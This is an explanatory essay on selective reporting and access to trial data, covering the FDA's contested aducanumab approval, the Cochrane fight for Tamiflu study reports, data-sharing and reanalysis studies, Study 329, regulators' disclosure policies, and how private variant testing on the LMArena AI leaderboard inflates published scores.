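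Biogen also made a more direct argument from a subgroup analysis, which found that ENGAGE patients who had received at least 14 infusions at the full dose had done about as well as patients in EMERGE. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* notes that Biogen carried out this analysis after the fact.

Choosing patients by the dose they received gives up the main advantage of a randomised trial. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, in both measured and unmeasured ways. After that, the dose depends partly on the patients, since those who receive every full dose are the ones who tolerated the drug, kept their appointments and stayed well enough to continue.

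A drug that does nothing can seem to work if only the patients who received every full dose are compared with the whole placebo group. In a hypothetical trial of such a drug, half of the patients in each group are robust and worsen by 1 point, and half are frail and worsen by 2.5, so both groups worsen by 1.75 points on average. If 80% of the robust patients and 40% of the frail ones on the drug receive every full dose, two-thirds of the fully dosed patients are robust. These fully dosed patients worsen by only 1.5 points on average, so they appear to do a quarter of a point better than the placebo group.

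Comparing them only with placebo patients who also received every infusion removes part of this bias. But ARIA interrupts treatment mostly in people taking the drug, so the two groups are still selected differently. The analysis presented to the FDA used propensity score matching, which pairs treated patients with placebo patients who had similar recorded characteristics, but cannot account for differences that nobody recorded. By this method, patients with more than eight uninterrupted full doses did similarly well in both trials, but results for patients with an intermediate number of these doses still differed between the trials.

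### The statistician's tests

Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, tested the dose explanation by checking its implications. If it were right, the high dose should have worked better than the low dose after the protocol change. In EMERGE, the low dose did better among patients treated under the new protocol, and in ENGAGE the two doses did about equally well. People without the gene variant should also have benefited most, because they had been allowed the full dose all along and had generally received more of the drug. In both trials, they generally benefited less than the carriers.

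Massie's comparisons also have the weakness of dividing patients into smaller groups after the results were known, and none of them proves that the dose did not matter. But Biogen needed the dose explanation to hold in order to discount a failed trial of 1,653 people, while Massie only had to show that it did not hold consistently.

The second explanation was that ENGAGE's high-dose group included a few patients with unusually fast decline. Massie found that removing three of the four outliers did not change the result. The neurologists had the stronger argument on some points. According to the House committees' papers, the background material for the council showed that ENGAGE was sensitive to outliers across a range of cut-offs, and Massie's choice of three was selective. Even so, fast decliners can end up in any group by chance, and an analyst who removes them after seeing the result is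 excluding patients because of their outcomes.

Massie thought EMERGE might be the anomalous trial. After the protocol change, its placebo group had declined faster than ENGAGE's, which would make any drug look better. He told the FDA's outside advisers that the whole pattern "could be explained by a randomly worsened placebo", according to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*. The neurologists replied that the decline had stayed below the 2 points that Biogen assumed when it planned the trial. A decline of that size is unremarkable, but the placebo group could still have worsened faster than ENGAGE's by chance.

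The FDA's clinical pharmacologists, who study how doses relate to effects, supported the neurologists. They calculated that chance was extremely unlikely to have produced the favourable results across all doses and outcomes. The statisticians objected that this calculation redefined a false positive after the results were in. Under the new definition, adding an outcome on which the drug had almost no effect could make the evidence look stronger. Under the trial's stricter plan, formal testing should have stopped once the low dose failed in EMERGE, leaving the secondary outcomes exploratory.

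The data themselves were less contentious. After the trials stopped, Biogen could have seen which treatment each participant had received, so the FDA audited clinics that had taken part in both trials. It found no sign of improper data handling, and the final analysis excluded everything collected after the March 2019 announcement.

### A year of joint work

In May 2019, two months after Biogen stopped the trials, its head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the results at a conference with Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neurology reviewers. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, and at that meeting in June the company and the agency agreed to analyse the data together.

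The joint group first met on 2 July, with Massie and his superiors attending. Its first task was to complete the unfinished trials "virtually", by simulating the missing results. A small team from both sides would talk twice a week. According to the minutes, the group was to keep "scientific rigor and equipoise" and feel proud of driving the work forward. The FDA had set out five possible conclusions, including that the drug was ineffective and that Biogen needed to run another trial.

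In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between Biogen and the FDA from July 2019 to July 2020, when Biogen completed its application. They found no official record of 66 of the calls and exchanges. Biogen took the notes at the working meetings and sent them to the FDA.

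The statisticians helped decide whether the early stop had made the data unusable. In September 2019 Massie told colleagues in the biostatistics office that the drug lacked the substantial evidence of effectiveness that the law requires. From about October, the neurologists stopped inviting the statisticians to the group's working meetings, where the analysis of ENGAGE was under way. Massie had suggested exploring propensity score matching, but nobody consulted him on the final model. In October the neurologists also told Biogen that the evidence pointed towards full approval. According to the statisticians, when the application arrived, Dunn told them to concentrate on EMERGE and said they did not have to review ENGAGE.

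A reviewer who has spent a year building an analysis with the sponsor must later judge work that is partly his own. Public Citizen (2020), a consumer group, told the FDA that the collaboration had "dangerously compromised" its reviewers' independence. However, at the June meeting, before the joint work began, Dunn's team already considered EMERGE exceptionally persuasive if the early stop had not distorted it, and Dunn thought it might be "a home run". The collaboration therefore did not create the neurologists' enthusiasm, but it may have protected it, because the colleagues most likely to object were no longer taking part.

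### One briefing document for two parties

Before approving a contested drug, the FDA often consults a committee of outside experts. The sponsor and the agency normally write separate briefing documents, which lets the experts compare the two accounts. For aducanumab, the sponsor and the agency wrote one document together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs.

Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* summarises the document's argument that the failure of ENGAGE did not cancel the persuasive result of EMERGE. The statisticians first saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due. Massie's dissent, which called for a new trial, became the last appendix and began on page 246. The FDA's staff once asked Biogen to take a paragraph that the agency had written and move it into the company's own section. Oakes (2020), in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*,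 reported that some committee members had trouble telling the FDA's view from Biogen's.

The committee met on 6 November 2020 and voted on four questions. The vote counts come from a press release, GlobeNewswire's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee's Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease* (2020).

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without regard for ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
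| Does Study 103, a small earlier trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The first question asked the experts to disregard ENGAGE, the failed trial. This was similar to how journals had left doctors unaware of failed antidepressant trials, except that the experts knew about ENGAGE, and FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) called it a negative study later in the document. According to Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing*, the panel praised the statistical review and reasoned that either trial could be the anomaly. Massie's analysis had reached the experts although it was in the appendix, and they found it more convincing than the main text.

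The FDA's internal council discussed the drug on 31 March and 7 April 2021. Its members agreed that EMERGE was positive and ENGAGE negative, and most found that the evidence fell short of the standard for full approval. They recommended a third trial. None of the members had attended the first meeting of the joint group with Biogen. One member argued that mistakenly approving the drug would do more harm than mistakenly refusing it, because millions of people might take a drug that carried a risk of ARIA and did not help them.

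### Approval on a different question

Near the end of the council's discussion, one senior official suggested another route, accelerated approval. Under it, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease because of its effect on a surrogate outcome, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for what patients care about. The sponsor must provide substantial evidence that the drug changes the surrogate, and the change must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The sponsor must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

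The surrogate for aducanumab was amyloid plaque. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, met senior colleagues on 26 April to decide whether to approve the drug. Cavazzoni and the heads of the agency's cancer and biologics centres supported accelerated approval. Sylva Collins, who directed the biostatistics office, opposed any kind of approval. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021.

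Dunn (2021) explained the decision to the advisory committee's chairman in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*. The conflicting trials had left doubt about the drug's benefit to patients, and accelerated approval exists for drugs with such doubt. Both trials showed that aducanumab removes plaque, and nobody seriously disputed this.

The evidence was weakest on whether reducing plaque was likely to help patients. In ENGAGE, the drug reduced plaque, but patients did no better than those on placebo. In EMERGE, Massie found little or no correlation between how much plaque a patient lost and how that patient fared. The pharmacologists answered that correlations across individual patients can mislead even when the link across groups is strong, and that group averages from several trials showed such a link. The statisticians thought this link depended too much on Study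 103, the smallest and shortest of the three trials.

The FDA had also changed its position. In its 2018 guidance, it said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on amyloid would predict a benefit. At the committee's November meeting, Dunn had said that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate. The FDA told Congress that it later relied partly on results from two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, some of which were not available in November. It did not take the new question back to the committee. Three of the advisers resigned, and one called the approval probably the worst in recent American history.

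Later evidence was more favourable to the FDA's view of amyloid. In a trial of 1,795 patients, lecanemab slowed decline on the same scale by 0.45 points (95% interval 0.23 to 0.67), and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. The result makes it more plausible that removing plaque can help, but it does not show that aducanumab helped, because antibodies differ in what they bind to and how much plaque they remove.

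### The FDA's defence, and who had the last word

The FDA's rules allow reviewers to work closely with a sponsor, and the agency regards advising sponsors as part of its job. No new kind of Alzheimer's treatment had reached the market since 2003, and two identical trials with opposite results deserved a careful look. An FDA internal review of May 2021 found that the contacts before the application were unusually extensive but found no evidence that they were improper. It was more critical of the joint briefing document, finding it inappropriate when the agency's own experts disagreed.

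The House committees were more critical in December 2022, after an 18-month investigation. They accused the FDA of following an atypical process and recommended that it record all substantive contacts with sponsors and set rules for joint documents. The agency told Fortune (2022) that it had to interact often with companies to get the information it needed. That is a fair answer to the complaint about the number of meetings, but it does not explain why the statisticians missed so many of them. The FDA could keep the benefit of working closely with sponsors by having one team advise the sponsor and another review the application. The second team would start with less knowledge of the data, which is a disadvantage in a case this complicated.

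FDA policy also provides that if staff from different disciplines cannot agree, the question should go to their managers and, if necessary, to the head of the drug centre. The neurologists realised how deep the disagreement was only about ten days before the briefing document was due, though Massie had reached his conclusion a year earlier. With a decision planned for December, nobody took the dispute higher before the committee met. Dunn's office had the authority to sign the approval. The statisticians objected in writing but could not block it.

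The neurologists' closeness to Biogen can help explain why they pressed for full approval, which the outside experts and most of the council rejected. It explains the final decision less well, because officials who had not been in the joint group also supported accelerated approval. That route used a different standard, which the existing evidence could more easily meet.

### A drug without an answer

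The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although Biogen had tested the drug only in people with early-stage disease. Biogen and the FDA narrowed it after a month of criticism. At launch the drug cost $56,000 a year. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies, which ended most hope of sales. Biogen withdrew its European application the same month, after the EMA's medicines committee had recommended against approval.

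The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial. PharmaVoice reports that the drug's makers pulled it from the market in early 2024 and cancelled the trial. According to Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?*, the trial had more than 200 sites when Biogen began to shut it down. It was the third large trial the FDA's council had asked for, and without its results nobody can say whether EMERGE or ENGAGE was misleading.

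## Tamiflu: outside researchers and the clinical study reports

The FDA staff who disagreed about aducanumab worked for an agency that had Biogen's data. Researchers outside a regulator usually start with journal articles, and it can take them years to get more detailed trial records. A group from Cochrane, an international network of researchers who review medical evidence, needed about four years to obtain the full study reports on Roche's flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu), which is closely related to Relenza.

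### Ten trials behind the stockpiles

Before the flu pandemic of 2009, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu. The US health department, Australia's regulator and the EMA were among the public bodies that expected the drug to prevent complications or keep people out of hospital. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, traced most and perhaps all of these claims to one 2003 article, which pooled ten trials that Roche had run in the late 1990s. The FDA knew the same trials and concluded that they did not show that Tamiflu reduced complications. It made Roche say so on the label and cited the company for breaking the law by claiming otherwise.

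Cochrane's earlier review had relied on the article that pooled ten trials. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that only two of the ten had appeared in journals, so nobody outside Roche could check the other eight. The Cochrane reviewers asked for the data, did not get enough to verify the article's claim, and dropped it from their update that December.

According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, medical writers in direct contact with Roche's marketing department drafted papers on Tamiflu with instructions about the conclusion, though at least one listed author denied that his paper was ghost-written.

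### Four years of requests

In December 2009 Roche publicly promised full study reports for the ten trials "within the coming days". It then supplied about 3,200 pages, without the trial protocols or the full history of their amendments. The reviewers kept asking for the full reports, and Doshi and his co-authors later published Roche's answers next to their own replies.

Roche gave several reasons for not sharing the full reports. It said that another research group was already working on a similar analysis, and that the reviewers had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement would have kept the data secret and forbidden the reviewers to reveal that the agreement existed. Roche also said that the reviewers already had all the detail they needed, and that examining medicines in such detail was the job of regulators. It doubted that some of the reviewers were independent,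 and objected that they copied journalists into their emails.

Members of the group had criticised the drug in public, so the doubt about their independence had some basis. But a critic's bias is a reason to check the critic's analysis, which others could do only if they also had the data. Roche also asked to see an analysis plan before it would consider further trials. The reviewers thought this reasonable and sent a published protocol in December 2010.

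The EMA did not have the full study reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. This weakened the argument that regulators had already checked everything. The agency released what it held, and in 2011 the reviewers received tens of thousands of pages under its rules on access to documents.

The *BMJ* published the correspondence with Roche and campaigned for the release of the rest of the clinical study reports. Roche agreed to release them in 2013, and the reviewers then had complete reports.

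### What the reports showed

In *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014), Jefferson, Jones and colleagues set out to review every placebo-controlled trial of Tamiflu and Relenza using these documents instead of journal articles. The companion *BMJ* article, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), gives the results for Tamiflu. The team obtained study reports for 83 trials and used 20 in its formal analysis.

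In adults, Tamiflu shortened the time until symptoms first eased by 16.8 hours (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 25.1), in an illness that lasted about a week on placebo. It shortened that time by 29 hours in otherwise healthy children but had no measurable effect in children with asthma. The drug caused one extra case of nausea for every 28 adults treated and one of vomiting for every 22. Taken as prevention, it reduced the number of people who fell ill with flu by 55%, but the trials provided no evidence that it stopped people passing on the virus.

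The team found no difference in hospital admissions among adults (p = 0.84). The confidence interval extended slightly less than one percentage point in either direction. Few adults in such trials go to hospital, so even a large relative reduction could fit within that interval. If 1% were admitted on placebo, for example, a drug that halved the risk would lower the rate by only half a percentage point. The trials therefore gave governments no evidence that Tamiflu would reduce admissions, but they did not rule out a worthwhile reduction.

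Investigators reported one fewer case of pneumonia for every 100 adults treated, a statistically significant difference. But no study report mentioned confirming the diagnosis with an X-ray or laboratory test, and the effect was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed form to record pneumonia. Five trials have less statistical power than the whole set, so this does not rule out a real benefit. The discrepancy shows why the reviewers wanted the study reports, since a journal article would be unlikely to include the form.

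### The Lancet reanalysis

In 2015 *The Lancet* published *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, by Dobson, Whitley, Pocock and Monto, who had Roche's raw data on 4,328 adults in nine trials. The Multiparty Group for Advice on Science, a foundation, funded their work with a grant that Roche had given it for the purpose. Their view of the drug was clearly more favourable.

| | Study reports (*BMJ*, 2014) | Patient data (*Lancet*, 2015) |
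|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | All adults in the trials | Adults with confirmed flu |
| Symptoms, confirmed flu | Not used | 25.2 hours shorter |
| Symptoms, all adults | 16.8 hours shorter | 17.8 hours shorter |
| Chest complications | "Pneumonia" reported by investigators: 1 percentage point fewer | Complications treated with antibiotics: 4.9% v 8.7% on placebo |
| Hospital admissions | No significant difference | 0.6% v 1.7% on placebo |

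The two teams' results on symptoms were almost identical when they analyzed the same patients. Their headline figures differ because Dobson's team led with the results for infected patients, as Glaxo Wellcome had done with Relenza. Elashoff's objection to that choice applies here too.

The Cochrane reviewers also objected that the trials identified many infections by a rise in antibodies after the patient had started treatment. If Tamiflu weakens that rise, some treated patients with flu would count as uninfected, and the infected patients in the two arms would no longer be comparable.

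The results for hospital admissions also conflict less than they appear to. Suppose that two-thirds of the adults had flu and that Tamiflu did nothing for the rest. A reduction of 1.1 points among the infected would then be about 0.7 points among all adults, which is within the *BMJ* interval. Very few patients were admitted, so a handful of admissions among the uninfected could hide such an effect, or a handful among the infected could help create the appearance of one.

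The teams also defined complications differently. Because Dobson's team had a record for each patient, it could limit its count to chest complications that began more than 48 hours after the patient entered the trial and that a doctor treated with antibiotics. The 48-hour rule excludes illness that had probably begun before the drug could act, and requiring antibiotics is stricter than relying on an investigator's report alone. But a prescription shows only that the doctor was worried and, like the original forms, does not confirm pneumonia.

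Roche's indirect funding is a fair reason to examine these choices, but it cannot explain the symptom result, because critics of the drug had reached the same result independently. A later overview, *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, reports general agreement that Tamiflu shortens symptoms by up to a day in healthy adults and adolescents. The two sides still disagreed about how it does so. The Cochrane group suspected a general effect on symptoms, while the Roche-sponsored investigators suspected a specific effect on the virus. No randomised trials could settle whether the drug prevents severe illness or death, but observational studies suggested that it lowers the risk of death in severely ill patients. On that basis, the overview supported treating patients in hospital and keeping stockpiles. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept recommending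 the drugs after the 2014 reviews, according to a timeline by the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford.

### What study reports can and cannot replace

A study report mainly helps an outsider find out what a sponsor planned and measured, and what it left unpublished. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medicines for the public health system, compared the documents behind 16 of its assessments. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* states that study reports had complete information on 90% of the required items about methods and outcomes, compared with 46% for journal articles. The Cochrane group learned from the Tamiflu reports about serious adverse events that the published papers had not mentioned.

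In *Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency reduce reporting biases?*, Rohner, Grabik and colleagues (2017) measured how much such reports can change a conclusion. They studied drugs that treat anaemia in cancer patients by stimulating red blood cell production. In the published comparisons, the drugs improved patients' scores on an anaemia symptom questionnaire by an average of 5.51 points. Six unpublished comparisons in the agency's files showed almost no benefit (0.20 points). Including them lowered the average improvement to 3.21 points, below the 4 points that the researchers considered noticeable to patients.

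Of the 127 results available both publicly and in the EMA's files, 80 differed between the two sources, but the differences hardly affected the averages. The study reports were therefore useful mainly for their unpublished results. However, the EMA held documents on only 17 of the 94 trials.

An outsider needs the raw data to rerun a trial's analysis under other assumptions, as the FDA's statisticians do. Dobson's team could not have applied its 48-hour rule without it. The analyst also needs the blank form in the study report, because a column headed "pneumonia" does not show what the investigator had to tick. None of the anaemia trial reports that Rohner's team received contained completed case report forms, so nobody could have used those reports for the kind of check that Marciniak made on rosiglitazone.

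### How often outsiders get the data

In *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022) listed 292 main studies behind medicines that the EU approved after positive EMA opinions from 2017 to 2019. They picked 62 at random and asked their 40 sponsors for the raw data, sending each sponsor up to four emails. Some sponsors referred them to a data-sharing platform.

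The researchers received data for 10 of the 62 studies (16%), from six sponsors, after a median of 253 days. For 13 of the other 52 studies, sponsors replied that an extension was still running. They cited confidentiality for nine, and for others they saw too little scientific merit in the request. Forty of the 52 studies belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy.

One researcher then reanalysed the 10 studies from their protocols, without seeing the study reports or articles. Two colleagues compared his results with the published ones and judged that the conclusions on the primary endpoints matched in all 10 studies, though in five only after further checking. Some of his numbers differed from the published ones. In one trial of the antidepressant esketamine, he found an effect of 0.57 instead of 0.45 because the files lacked a clear randomisation list and he included six patients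 who had not been randomised. None of the 10 studies had switched its primary endpoint, though the team thought that one article presented a failed result too favourably.

Outsiders could not check 84% of the trials, even though the medicines were on sale across Europe. More reassuringly, the trials they could check were sound, which suggests that large company trials seldom get their main analysis wrong. Siebert's team had predicted that more than 95% of the shared trials would be reproducible.

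The reassuring reading has two limits. First, ten trials is a small sample. If a quarter of all shareable trials were irreproducible, ten chosen at random would still all pass about 6% of the time. Second, and more importantly, the sponsors chose which data to share, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 52 missing trials are worse than the 10. A company that knows of a weakness in a trial has the most reason to refuse, but data may also be missing for reasons unrelated to quality, such as an unfinished extension or a slow legal department.

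Access is easier for trials that a sponsor has already listed for sharing. In a parallel project, Siebert's team got agreement to share data for 90% of 62 trials chosen at random from the main data-sharing platforms. Sponsors also seem less willing to share data for checking their own results than for other uses. In one survey of people who run trials, 97% said they would share data for a meta-analysis, which combines trials, but only 73% would for a reanalysis.

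### Study 329, where the conclusion reversed

Few researchers use shared data to check a trial. Siebert and colleagues found 88 publications based on data from three large platforms. Three of these publications were reanalyses. One agreed with the original article, and one suggested that the original had overestimated the drug's effect. The third, *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2015), contradicted the original.

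Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran the eight-week trial in the 1990s and compared paroxetine with placebo and an older drug, imipramine. The 2001 article on the trial called paroxetine generally well tolerated and effective.

Le Noury's team tested the outcomes named in the protocol. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Neither drug did better than placebo on any of the planned outcomes. The favourable results in the 2001 article came from outcomes that the protocol had not specified.

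The reanalysis also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients on paroxetine than the article had reported. For this, the team needed the case report forms, because the sponsor's staff had coded several such events as "emotional lability", a term that also covers ordinary mood swings. The team could view the forms only through a remote connection, one page at a time, and managed to review the forms for about a third of the patients.

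The article disclosed that several of the researchers had worked for plaintiffs in lawsuits over antidepressants, and critics could hold this against it. But checking that the drug failed on the planned outcomes requires no judgement about individual patients, and anyone with the protocol and the data can repeat that test. The case can't be used to estimate how often such reversals happen, because the team chose a trial that was already notorious for misreporting.

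### What regulators now release

An outsider who cannot persuade a sponsor to share trial data can ask a regulator for it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has two policies on such access. Under policy 0043, which dates from 2010, anyone can request documents the agency holds. In the annexes to its annual report for 2025, the EMA (2026) counted 732 requests that year. It granted full or partial access in 309 cases and refused in 14, ten of them to protect commercial interests, while 421 requests were still queued and not yet started. Drug companies made 45% of the requests and academic researchers 18%, so the policy serves competitors at least as much as independent reviewers.

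Under policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the EMA publishes the clinical reports in new applications without waiting for a request. It halted most of this work in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023. In 2025 it published about 2.4 million pages from 92 procedures, 49 of which were first applications for a medicine. The policy also includes a second stage, in which the agency would publish raw data. In 2022 Siebert's team found no date for this stage, and the figures for 2025 still cover only overviews, summaries and study reports.

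Canada reached a similar position partly because of Tamiflu. Peter Doshi asked Health Canada, the country's regulator, for study reports on Tamiflu, Relenza and three vaccines, and the department demanded a confidentiality agreement, as Roche had. In 2018 a federal court ruled the demand unreasonable. Under regulations in force since March 2019, most clinical information in an application stops being confidential once Health Canada has decided on the product. The department then publishes it online with personal details removed, and people can request the files on older products. These rules, too, give access to study reports but not to patient datasets.

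### Privacy, trade secrets and bad reanalyses

Regulators as well as companies have argued against full release. Eichler, Abadie and colleagues, senior staff of the EMA and of the French, British and Dutch agencies, wrote *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (2012). They agreed with the Tamiflu reviewers that trial data are not a commercial secret, since most patients who volunteer expect to contribute to medical knowledge. But they saw three risks in simply putting every dataset online.

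Someone might recognise a patient from trial data, especially in a trial of a very rare disease. Eichler's group considered the risk small and manageable, and sponsors seldom cite it. In Siebert's study, they gave privacy as a reason for only one of the 52 missing datasets. Removing identifying details can also remove data that researchers need. One sponsor had deleted patients' body weight from two trials of a diabetes drug, which made it impossible to check the effect on weight. A secure data room avoids some of this loss. The analyst works on the sponsor's or a platform's computer and cannot copy the patient records. Siebert's team used a monitored connection of this kind for three trials and was able to complete its reanalyses. The same arrangement can be slow when the material is thousands of scanned forms, as in Study 329.

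Competitors might also use the data to design their own trials or to look for damaging results to publicise. Companies make a large share of the requests to the EMA, which suggests that the interest is real. A regulator can black out manufacturing details and unannounced plans without hiding how patients fared. Controlled access can also require users to keep to a stated purpose.

The regulators worried most about bad science. Independent researchers have careers to advance and earlier opinions to defend, and Eichler's group thought "ego trumps money" more often than not. Critics who run many tests get false alarms just as sponsors do, and a false alarm about a vaccine can do harm before anyone corrects it. Eichler's group proposed that researchers submit a full analysis plan before receiving any data, and asked whether they would accept inspections like those sponsors undergo.

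Siebert's team had done more than that proposal required, since a journal had approved the team's plan in advance as a Registered Report. Pfizer still refused the team's request for data from one trial, saying the approach lacked scientific merit. Registering a plan protects readers against a careless reanalysis, but a sponsor that controls access to the data can still refuse to share them.

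## Public AI leaderboards: undisclosed test runs and chosen test conditions

The developer of an AI model usually decides which of its test results to publish. Most tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or puzzle games, with a rule for scoring the answers. A model takes a benchmark through a test set-up (often called a harness), the software that gives it the tasks and determines which tools it may use, how long it may work and how much of its earlier work it can see. The run-level data are the transcripts and scores of every attempt at every task, and they correspond to the patient data of a trial. Readers rarely see them. Instead, they see average scores in the model card or system card (a report that the developer publishes at release) or on a leaderboard (a public ranking of models from many developers).

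### Votes between anonymous answers

University researchers launched the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, in 2023. Each visitor writes their own request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. By spring 2025 the site had collected about 3 million votes.

Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the Arena uses a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each model the score that best fits all the votes, including votes between other models. If two models have scores A and B, the chance that the first beats the second is

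1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400)).

Ignoring ties, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined about 2 million recorded contests with the ranking history of 243 models from 42 developers. The Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names but removed those contests from the data it released. To find these models, the team ran a program on the site from January to March 2025 that took part in 5,864 contests and asked the anonymous models who they were. Replies from models with code names such as "gaia" and "kronus" identified them as Llama, trained by Meta.

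The team found 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard this way, all shortly before Meta released Llama 4, as well as ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The counts are approximate because models can misidentify their developer, and 14 others did not name one. Meta may have had the most partly because the three months included its preparations for the Llama 4 release.

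The Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of these private models, so a developer could test many variants and release the one that did best. Singh and colleagues showed that Meta could have chosen its best result, but they could not show that the model it published had scored highest, because they did not see the private scores.

A separate problem was that Meta's public entry, a version of its model Maverick "optimized for conversationality", differed slightly from the version users could get. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Maverick reached second place in April 2025, and that users found it worse than its rank suggested.

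### What the best of 27 gains by luck

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Each variant's score is its true strength plus an error, because a limited number of visitors voted on it. Some scores come out too high and others too low, and a developer that publishes the highest is choosing the variant with the luckiest error. Chen and Tyler (1999) give a formula for the average size of the largest of n such errors, measured in standard errors:

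Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance from the average of a normal distribution. For 27 variants, 0.5264^(1/27) is about 0.9765, and Φ⁻¹(0.9765) is about 1.99. The published score will be about two standard errors too high on average, even though the developer has not altered any votes. The effect grows slowly with the number of variants, from 1.5 standard errors for ten to 2.5 for a hundred.

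On the Arena's scale, the standard error of a score is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. With 3,000 votes for each variant, it is 6.3 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 13 points too high. A model with a 13-point advantage over another wins less than 52% of the votes between them. Few users would notice that difference, but it can move a model several places up the ranking.

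Singh's team tried this on the real site by entering the same image model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is well within the margin of error (p is about 0.27, by a rough calculation from the published intervals), but a developer could still have published the 1069 and withdrawn the 1052. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Luck alone is a less likely explanation for that gap (p is about 0.03).

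Real variants differ because developers train them in different ways, which makes the advantage larger. In the team's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. This result depends on the team's assumption about how much the variants differ in true strength. A summary box in the paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants, which conflicts with the main text.

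Much of this gain can be real, although the team's formula treats all of it as bias. Suppose the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example from the paper's appendix, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The best of 27 would then score about 42 points above the average variant. Only about 4 of those points would be luck, and the other 38 would reflect Arena voters' real preference for that model.

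The practice is still unfair to a developer that enters only one model. In another of the team's simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer had tested several variants and the stronger family's developer had tested only one. Arena voters may also not want the same things as the people who will use the model, so the winning variant may not be the best choice for users such as a hospital or a bank.

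Private tests also give a developer more of the visitors' questions. When Singh's team tested three variants instead of one, it collected about three times as large a share of them. Old questions are useful for training, since visitors repeated 7.3% of those from December 2024 word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, the team trained three versions of a small model. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a Llama model on 500 Arena questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the training had mostly taught it to do well on the Arena's kind of question.

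### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants, Singh's formula gives an upper limit of nearly 18 points, and Chen and Tyler's gives about 14. The two sides therefore differ by only a few points on the advantage due to luck. The much larger figures come from assumed differences between variants, and LMArena fairly objected that the team had chosen the size of those differences itself. It added that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

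LMArena also argued, correctly, that the error disappears as new visitors vote on the released model, but this takes time. If the best of 27 equal variants starts 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 2,000 votes reduce the error to about 8 points, and another 9,000 reduce it to about 3. Developers usually want to announce a high rank at launch, when luck affects the score most.

LMArena pointed out that an AI model, not human voters, had judged the 500 questions in the training experiment. The experiment therefore suggests that Arena data would help a model on the Arena, but does not measure how much.

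The two sides also disagreed about who knew of private testing. Singh's team had found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew they could enter several. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. According to LMArena, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models there since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. The authors state that Cohere had never tested models privately before running the paper's experiments.

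LMArena promised to state that every developer may test several variants and to mark the models it had retired from voting. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the published score "provisional" until 2,000 people had voted on the released model. The ten-variant threshold is generous, because the top score among ten equally good variants with 3,000 votes each is about 10 points too high and would carry no label.

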